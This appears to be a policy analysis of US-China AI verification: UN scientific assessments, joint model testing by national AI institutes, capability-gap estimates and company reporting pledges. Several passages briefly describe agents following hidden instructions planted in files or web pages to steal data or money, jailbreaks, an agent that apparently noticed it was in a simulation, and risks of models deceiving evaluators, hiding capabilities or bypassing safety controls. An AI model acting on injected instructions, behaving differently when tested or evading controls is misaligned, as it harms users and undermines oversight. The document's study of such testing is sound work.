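The other view is that assessments can be useful by turning scattered facts into common knowledge, even if they reveal nothing new about AI. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the panel's report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A government can ignore one worrying paper by claiming that it never saw it or that its own scientists disagree. Those claims are harder to make about a well-publicised report written partly by its own nationals.

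A hypothetical example shows why common knowledge differs from new information. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both privately worry that AI agents could escape their test environments. Each wants talks if the other does too. If both propose talks, each gains 4 points. A government that proposes them alone looks weak and loses 6 points, while one that stays silent neither gains nor loses. Proposing talks is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will do the same is above 60%, the point at which the expected gain (4 × 0.6) equals the expected loss (6 × 0.4). Neither government knows whether the other is worried, so each puts that chance at 50% and stays silent.

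If a perfect spy told Washington that Beijing was worried, Beijing would still see only an even chance that Washington was worried too. Beijing would therefore stay silent, and Washington, understanding this, would stay silent as well. A joint public statement would solve this problem because it would make both governments' worry common knowledge.

The statement works because both governments put their names to it. The Safety Report and the UN panel's report do less, because they make it common knowledge only that a large group of scientists is worried. The UN panel's two American and two Chinese members signed, as individuals, a report saying that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI are lacking. A Chinese scientist probably wouldn't sign something that Beijing strongly opposed, so the Chinese signatures suggest that Beijing can at least tolerate the claim. The American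 signatures are even weaker evidence of Washington's view, since Washington voted against appointing the people who signed.

The American boycott therefore takes little information away from the assessments, which can still draw on American papers, data and researchers. But it does a lot of damage to their value as common knowledge, because Beijing can no longer assume that the US government accepts their findings. China's support isn't strong evidence of its views either. Beijing gives up almost nothing by voting for a UN science panel and pleases the developing countries whose support it wants, so it would probably have voted the same way even if it didn't care about AI risk.

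Some evidence suggests that the findings are reaching Chinese readers. China Daily, a state-owned English-language newspaper, covered the 2026 Safety Report and quoted Bengio on the "daunting challenges" of AI's progress. Five days after the UN panel reported, a research centre at Fudan University published *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), an analysis with "Consensus" in its subtitle. The UN also issued the report's summary in Chinese. These publications help spread a shared vocabulary, but a newspaper article and an academic commentary fall well short of an official statement of the government's views.

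Governments may also need less of a shared account to bargain than supporters of these assessments suppose. In September 2026, seven months after voting against the panel's members, the US government agreed to its own AI dialogue with China, which shows that two governments can decide to talk without first endorsing the same report. Like the seismologists' work, an agreed account may matter more later, when the two governments have to decide which risks to discuss and what counts as an incident.

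### The Geneva Dialogue

The General Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its report and governments can respond. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel promised delegates a "common scientific starting point" on its *Preliminary Report* page, and the United Nations expected more than thirty of the panel's forty members to attend.

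Delegations had five days between the report's release and the opening session in Geneva, hardly enough for a foreign ministry to consult its own scientists and settle a position. The meeting also had no agreed text to negotiate. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, ministers and other participants hold discussions, and the two co-chairs, who in 2026 came from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary in their own name. A delegate can quote the panel in a speech without making any commitment, so a rival who hears the speech learns only that someone on the other side has read the report.

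Governments will have to do more at the second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. The panel will have a fuller annual report ready, and the co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities for governing AI. Governments will then have to accept or resist specific wording in front of one another. If American and Chinese diplomats both accept a sentence about, say, models that behave differently when tested, each side will learn something about the other's position that it could not learn from the scientists' report. The panel may not last much longer, since the General Assembly can decide whether to continue it during a wider review of digital policy that begins later that year.

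## What has joint testing of AI models revealed?

Governments that test an AI model together can produce new data, which the two big scientific assessments cannot do. Most joint testing has gone through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links public bodies that test AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

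The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates to November 2024, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and Britain became its coordinator. The American member, part of the standards agency NIST, also changed its name, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center now has "Super Intelligence" in its title.

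### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model's scores still differed by more than five percentage points between institutes, with Singapore's the lowest at 89.9%.

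The three teams then reviewed their code and the records of the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text it let the model write. A model that can solve a problem can still be marked wrong if the software stops it halfway or looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American team's 96.4% and the British team's 94.8%.

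On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the institutes' results differed because of deliberate choices about how to test the model. Scores combined precision (how much of the model's answer was right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gave). The model scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The American and British scores were more than nine points apart, although each institute gave a margin of error below half a point. The American institute had told the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Testers use the term "elicitation" for this work of bringing out a model's best performance.

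The institutes chose these benchmarks to study the process of testing, knowing the tests were probably too easy for leading models. If a Chinese institute had reported 89.9% for a Chinese model on which American testers got 96.4%, the Americans might well have suspected Beijing of understating what the model could do. In the pilot, a software problem caused the discrepancy, and the teams found it because they were willing to share their files with one another.

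### Mandarin without China

The Network presented its next exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to try to get the models to help with crimes, invade someone's privacy, infringe copyright or ignore their safety rules.

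Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The report names both models but doesn't match them to the scores. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. The figures come from a single run in each language, although the testers had checked a few languages for consistency beforehand.

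Another AI model also graded the responses, and its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The automated judge often passed responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, the tested model explained what kind of sample would work and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated judge passed this response, but the human reviewer did not.

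Australia ran its own version of the Mandarin tests, and Canada reviewed the Cantonese responses. The Canadian reviewers judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer made sense. For example, a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* failed as a test because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The Network could therefore test models in Chinese without China's participation, but it could not judge the responses by the standards of people who live in China.

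Another strand, led by Britain, covered hacking and included 130,000 test runs on questions supplied by France. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) mentions American input and analysis in this strand. However, neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the United States among the participants.

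### Agents that fail in several ways

In July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver, the Network published a third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). It tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, again without the United States.

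Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages and gave each agent 156 tasks per language. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The report doesn't name the two models. Model A, a larger closed model, passed between about 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed between 14% and 35%.

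An agent could fail a task in these tests without doing any harm. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools in some tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The low pass rates therefore reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behavior. They are also imprecise, because the institutes ran each model only once in each language. With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a score near Model A's 46% average by about eight points either way.

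Automated judges did worse here than in the language exercise. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Some agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity and used it to apply for an American Social Security number, then wrote that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might therefore behave differently with a real application form.

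Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office also tested two open models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly improved its success rate. They ran one benchmark with code that CAISI had written, so the exercise drew on American work, although the United States was not listed as a participant.

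Seah and colleagues report that making the models' output more random lowered Model E's success rate, but UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, says it lowered Model F's. The summary is probably wrong, since Seah and colleagues' full report gives the detailed results. Outsiders can't check which is right by repeating the test, because they don't know which models E and F are.

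### What the exercises taught one state about another

The Network's exercises taught its members a lot about how to test AI models, but very little about any country's undisclosed AI capabilities. The organisers described the scores as secondary to the methods. Anyone in China could have downloaded the named open-weight models and tested them. The anonymous scores can't be linked to a developer, so they don't help in judging any country's capabilities.

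China has also been able to learn from the exercises without joining, because the reports are public and Singapore added the prompts from the language exercise to its free testing software. But Chinese testers missed the practical experience of comparing logs and arguing over borderline answers with foreign counterparts. The seismologists in Geneva got that kind of experience with colleagues from the other side of the Cold War.

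Since 2025 the Network has concentrated on written guidance. The United States is still involved. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) said that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. By the time the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had completed their first guidance on making evaluations comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more guidance, especially on agents, but mentions no fourth joint exercise, and there was no sign of one by mid-October.

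According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), Britain and Canada have since agreed to explore "coordinated evaluations", which would again be tests between allies.

### When Britain tested unreleased American models

Joint testing came much closer to sharing private information in late 2024, when the American and British institutes examined two closed models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes had each model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before its public release.

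The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests, so "joint" is a slight overstatement. To test hacking, the US institute used 40 public challenges. The UK institute used 47, of which 32 were privately developed, and published the models' success rate on the "apprentice"-level ones. The results below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and compare each new model with the best of several models already available.

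| New model | Institute | New model's success rate | Best available model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | 36% | 46% |

In both tests, the two institutes disagreed about whether the new model was better at hacking. Some of the gaps mean little, since success rates of 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges differ by only one success, 13 versus 14. The gaps for o1 are larger, and a government that saw only one institute's results could have misjudged how far OpenAI had advanced. The o1 version they tested also had trouble using tools, which the testers had to work around.

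In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users with more time would probably get better performance from the model and bypass more of its safeguards. The scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of what the model could do. The institutes also said that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release.

Even with these limits, British officials learned things about American models that the public, and presumably the Chinese government, did not yet know. They may have learned more than they published, because UK AISI kept its biology findings on both models private. This is the clearest case so far of one country getting private information from another through joint testing.

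But Britain's access depended on the companies' consent and, as became clear in 2026, on Washington's. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cited Politico. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

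Access had at least partly recovered by October, when Britain's AI minister said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also cautioned, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume such arrangements are permanent. If Washington wants to test models before even Britain does, it is very unlikely to offer China early access to them.

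### What a test between rivals would need

The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on who holds the model, who writes the questions and who sees the scores.

If the model's owner runs it and foreign testers send in questions, the testers can't be sure which model is answering or whether the owner has weakened it for the test. The 2024 pilot suggests that deliberate weakening would be hard to prove. Singapore lost about six points on GSM8K by accident, so an owner who lost six points on purpose could also call it an accident. Testers who hold the model themselves can rule out many of these tricks, but they then have a copy of the technology the owner most wants to protect.

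A third party could hold both the model and the test questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a scheme of this kind that NIST started in July 2026. Developers submit models, outside experts submit questions, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so that nobody can train a model on the questions. A US-China version would need a host that both governments trusted, which rules out NIST. Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start because each side could run its own copy without a shared host. However, neither side would learn much about what the other was hiding.

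The test questions have to stay secret until the test, or the model's owner can train it to answer them. But questions about hacking or weapons also reveal what the testers know and fear, and an owner who runs the model can record every one. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a bad answer. NIST noted that views of what is harmful differ even between the United States and Britain. The two sides might agree more easily on how to test whether an agent escapes its test environment, since neither government wants that.

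Before any scores are known, the governments should agree on who will see them. If the model's owner can block publication, it will be tempted to release only reassuring results, and its rival will discount them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to use independent evaluators who control what they publish and disclose how much access they had. Government institutes can't be fully independent, because they answer to governments that care about the result. They could still agree that both will receive the full scores and that each can say publicly what it was allowed to test, while keeping dangerous details private.

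Even then, the owner would choose which model to submit, so a joint test, like the early inspections in Iraq, could produce accurate results about the wrong thing.

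## Can rival states measure AI capability on the same scale?

In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with test results that placed it about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on the model and estimated the gap at about eight months.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, but nobody had a clear answer. Even a clear answer would be hard to apply while testers disagree about whether the lead is two months or eight.

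### One model, two results

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table compares V4's scores with those of two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
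| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Hard science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three maths contests | School competition problems | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in all three maths contests and on FrontierScience, and nearly matched it on GPQA-Diamond. It fell far behind on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are also held-out (their questions are not public).

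### From scores to odds, and from odds to months

Averaging these percentages would be misleading, because a few extra points mean more on a hard test than on an easy one. CAISI instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models. The formula is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

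This is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher succeeds about 73% of the time, and one three units higher about 95%. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so CAISI looked for the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones.

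It then converted the abilities into points, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 got 1260, Opus 4.6 got 999 and V4 got 800, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 are 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power 2.3 is about 12. (CAISI's later reports give the scale as tenfold per 400 points, which would make it about 14. "Threefold" looks like rounding.)

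GPT-5.5's twelvefold advantage is in the odds of solving a task, not the number of tasks solved, so its effect depends on how often V4 succeeds. If V4 solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it nearly 60% of the time. But if V4 already solves it 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 can do only slightly better, which is why the maths contests barely separate the models.

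To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date and estimated when American models had reached V4's level. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

A gap measured in months depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose a Chinese model is 400 points behind the leading American model on a capability scale. If American models gain 50 points a month, the Chinese model is eight months behind, but if they gain 100 points a month, it is only four months behind. China would then seem to be catching up even though its model was still 400 points behind.

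### How fair was the test?

CAISI took several precautions. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones V4 did well on. It gave the five fields equal weight, limited how much text each model could process in the longer tasks, and ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly.

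These precautions guard against accidents and the crudest cherry-picking, but CAISI still had to decide what to measure. It gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the total and listed only one test in that field, ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did badly. A Chinese institute could honestly give that fifth to maths instead, and it would find a smaller gap.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. V4's results fit this assumption poorly, since V4 was about level with the American models in maths and far behind them in hacking. The eight-month figure averages over these differences, so a government that mainly fears cyberattacks should look at the hacking scores instead. V4's hacking score of 32% is itself partly an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of the tasks and used the formula to fill in the rest.

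Other criticisms concern CAISI's motives. In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, after a White House plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding roughly steady.

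The Commerce Department's control over publication is a more serious problem than its minister's boasting, which doesn't make the scores wrong. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not make up their minds. Choosing the benchmarks in advance doesn't stop officials from choosing which results to release. Chinese readers therefore have reason to wonder whether they would ever have seen an evaluation that embarrassed Washington.

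### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI has evaluated several other Chinese models. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but did not estimate its lag in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That makes the gap about six months overall and four months in hacking.

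CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations, so the fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may not reflect a real change. It added ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and no longer listed a test of abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak fields. On PortBench, which was used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 scored 44%, too close to tell apart.

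How strong Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looks depends heavily on the task. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general intelligence in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), although newer models had pushed it down to ninth by September. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, put it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the top American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

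Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2% but that the institutes had not named them, so a Chinese reader can't tell which models set the standard. Measurements on the same scale also vary slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month.

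Other testers have estimated different gaps. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In July, UK AISI put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

| Estimate | Models that trail | Tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
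| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models | Hacking | 4–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI's compares Chinese models with American ones. This probably explains only a little of the difference between the estimates, because many of the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese. The choice of tasks explains more. DeepSeek and CAISI tested the same model within weeks of each other, but DeepSeek found a gap of two months and CAISI found one of eight, mostly because CAISI used harder or less familiar tests.

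The rest comes from elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in maths without a prompt written by its developer, Z.ai. A drop of that size is large near the top of the scale, where a fall from 98% to 90% cuts the odds of success from 49 to 1 to 9 to 1. The developer knows best how to get good results from its own model, so a rival that tests the model without the developer's advice will tend to underrate it.

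For the capability tests, CAISI also had the American models' outer safeguards switched off, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do. But a Chinese institute would only have access to the public versions, which refuse more hacking tasks, so it might honestly report a smaller gap.

Sometimes the units differ too, with one source giving the gap as a percentage and another in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent" in October, the lowest on record. That is compatible with a lag of many months, because models of very different ability can score nearly the same on an easy test. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported estimates of the lag that ranged from three to nine months.

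Chinese readers also have reason to distrust estimates from a rival. In September the Chinese business site Huxiu published *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put China 3–12 months behind. An editor's note said that the report did not represent objective fact and that readers should read it critically, to learn how Americans think about Chinese AI.

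### A common method among allies

The Network, which still has no Chinese member, has tried to agree on how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from early 2026, sets out eight points on which the members agree:

1. Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
2. Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and adjust the test to match.
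4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. Describe each evaluation separately.
6. Make the main findings clear to people who aren't specialists.
7. Give margins of error and make tests realistic enough for the results to apply outside the laboratory.
8. Take account of different languages and cultures.

Most evaluators would accept these points, and CAISI's work on V4 satisfies many of them. It falls short on the second, because outsiders can't repeat the held-out tests, and on the eighth, because none of the nine benchmarks tests the model in Chinese.

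The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or what to test first when money and staff are short. They were also unsure how much information to share, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, rather than the model alone.

The Network's first best-practice guide, from July 2026, is for outside evaluators and builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on benchmark testing. According to UK AISI, the guide covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, ways to improve elicitation, and record-keeping. In 2024, three institutes got different scores for one model because their settings and scoring differed, so the guide should make it easier for members to avoid that problem or trace its cause.

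Three members also published answers to some of the open questions. France's institute recommends starting from the decision a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's institute describes how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but with "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as questions about weapons and effective ways to get round a model's safeguards.

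Chinese testers could follow the guide too. But guidance can't settle which tasks matter most, and the choice of tasks was the biggest reason for the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures.

### What Chinese standards measure

China's government has its own testing projects and risk lists. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). An American official could learn little from a high score on it about whether the model could break into a network.

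The two countries are closer on the most serious risks. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that in September China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that models may take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their capabilities and bypass safety controls. American and British testers share these concerns. An official in either country could use this list to open a discussion without first having to explain why the risks matter.

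But agreeing on a list of risks does not give states a shared way to measure them. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It also found that the framework does not impose duties that depend on how capable a model is. The companies may have done more tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. For now, though, there are few published Chinese results to compare with American ones, even if both sides agreed on a scale.

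The two governments want opposite results on political content. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and treated this as a sign of censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese regulator could see the same answers as compliance. Better statistics will not resolve this disagreement, so the two sides would do well to leave political content out of any joint scale.

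### "Super intelligence" or "AI"

States can agree on a term and still dispute its meaning. ISO, the international standards body, published a standard vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, and both countries' standards bodies take part in the committee behind it. The standard gives engineers common definitions of basic terms such as "AI system", but it predates ChatGPT and the current arguments about superintelligence and AI incidents.

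The new incident channel agreed at the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping covers "super intelligence" in the US text and "AI" in the Chinese text. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House nevertheless said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

The difference in wording is harmless if "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI, but researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the channel would not have covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were not superintelligent, though it probably would have under the Chinese wording. The White House's fact sheet on the summit does not resolve the difference, because it does not define "incident".

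Disagreement over what counts as "super intelligent" could cause trouble even if both governments act in good faith. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages a hospital's computers in the other, and the first government doesn't report it because it doesn't think the agent was "super intelligent". The second government would think the first had broken its promise to report such incidents. Agreed rules help states tell a breach from a difference of opinion only if both sides interpret them the same way. A short list of example incidents that must be reported would be more useful here than an agreed definition of intelligence.

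### The test a rival can't check

If a test's questions are public, they may end up in the data that developers use to train their models, and a model can then do well by remembering the answers. Developers may also tune their models to do well on famous benchmarks without meaning to cheat. Held-out tests, whose questions are kept private, protect against both, so they are better evidence of what a model can do with new problems.

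V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both of CAISI's held-out tests, which fits the suspicion that public benchmarks overstate its ability. But V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, so the gap can't be due only to the tests being held out. V4 may be weaker at long hacking and programming tasks.

Chinese experts can't see the PortBench questions, so they can't decide between these explanations by checking for faulty questions, unfair scoring, or tasks that happen to suit American models. They have to trust CAISI, which is hard when the minister responsible for it has declared that American AI dominates. If CAISI published the questions, its critics could check them, but developers could also train on them, and the test would lose its value.

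The test questions are also not protected quite equally. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers, so their developers never saw the questions. It reached the American models through cloud services, so it had to send those questions outside its own systems. Nothing suggests that an American developer used them, but a suspicious Chinese official would ask about that first, and CAISI would have trouble proving that it had not happened.

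The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles could partly serve as a shared scale, because a private foundation holds them rather than the US government. But Beijing may see little difference between an American foundation and an American agency. The puzzles are also only "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen them.

CAISI could make its own tests easier to trust by retiring each set of questions after about a year and publishing it with the models' answers. Before each test, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. Once the questions were released, Chinese scientists could confirm that nobody had swapped them, judge whether they were fair, and rerun them on V4, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. They still could not repeat the American half of the comparison, because they would not have the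 closed models with their safeguards switched off.

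## What do reporting pledges and incident channels add?

Joint tests and capability scales cover models that a developer has released or handed over. If something goes wrong inside a company, outsiders usually depend on somebody there to report it. Since 2024, AI companies have made several public promises about reporting, and the American and Chinese governments have tried, on and off, to set up a way to warn each other about accidents.

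### What companies have promised to report

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Three of the twenty were Chinese: Zhipu AI (now Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2), MiniMax and 01.AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it would do if it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level.

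METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework by March 2025, none of them Chinese. No official body checks whether the frameworks are any good or whether the companies follow them.

A Chinese official can learn from the American frameworks which abilities each company says would make it stop, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. These are stated intentions, and a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. The official also can't learn from the framework how close an unreleased model has come to the limit. The signatories agreed to give trusted parties, such as their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, so the most useful information may reach the US government but not China's.

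The G7 group of rich democracies has a separate scheme, which grew out of the Hiroshima Process on AI it began in 2023. Under it, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a standard questionnaire in February 2025 about companies' practices, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. It published the first answers that April. Twenty organisations filed in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese company did. Filing is voluntary, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate, and the OECD does not verify the answers.

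Anthropic's and OpenAI's filings show that such a questionnaire can add little to what a well-informed rival already knows. Both companies had already published their main risk policies, and the questions are mostly about a company's methods rather than its findings. A company can describe its incident procedure in full without mentioning any incidents. The filings are more useful for comparing companies, because every company answers the same questions. A smaller government without AI specialists might well find them a good introduction.

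At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, American and Indian developers pledged to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The companies compile the statistics themselves, and the pledge has no auditor. Usage figures might help a foreign government judge how fast AI is spreading through another country's economy, but not what the next model can do.

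A company could keep every one of these promises without ever warning a foreign government about an accident. Such warnings have been left to governments, and the United States and China have made slow progress on them.

### Geneva and Lima

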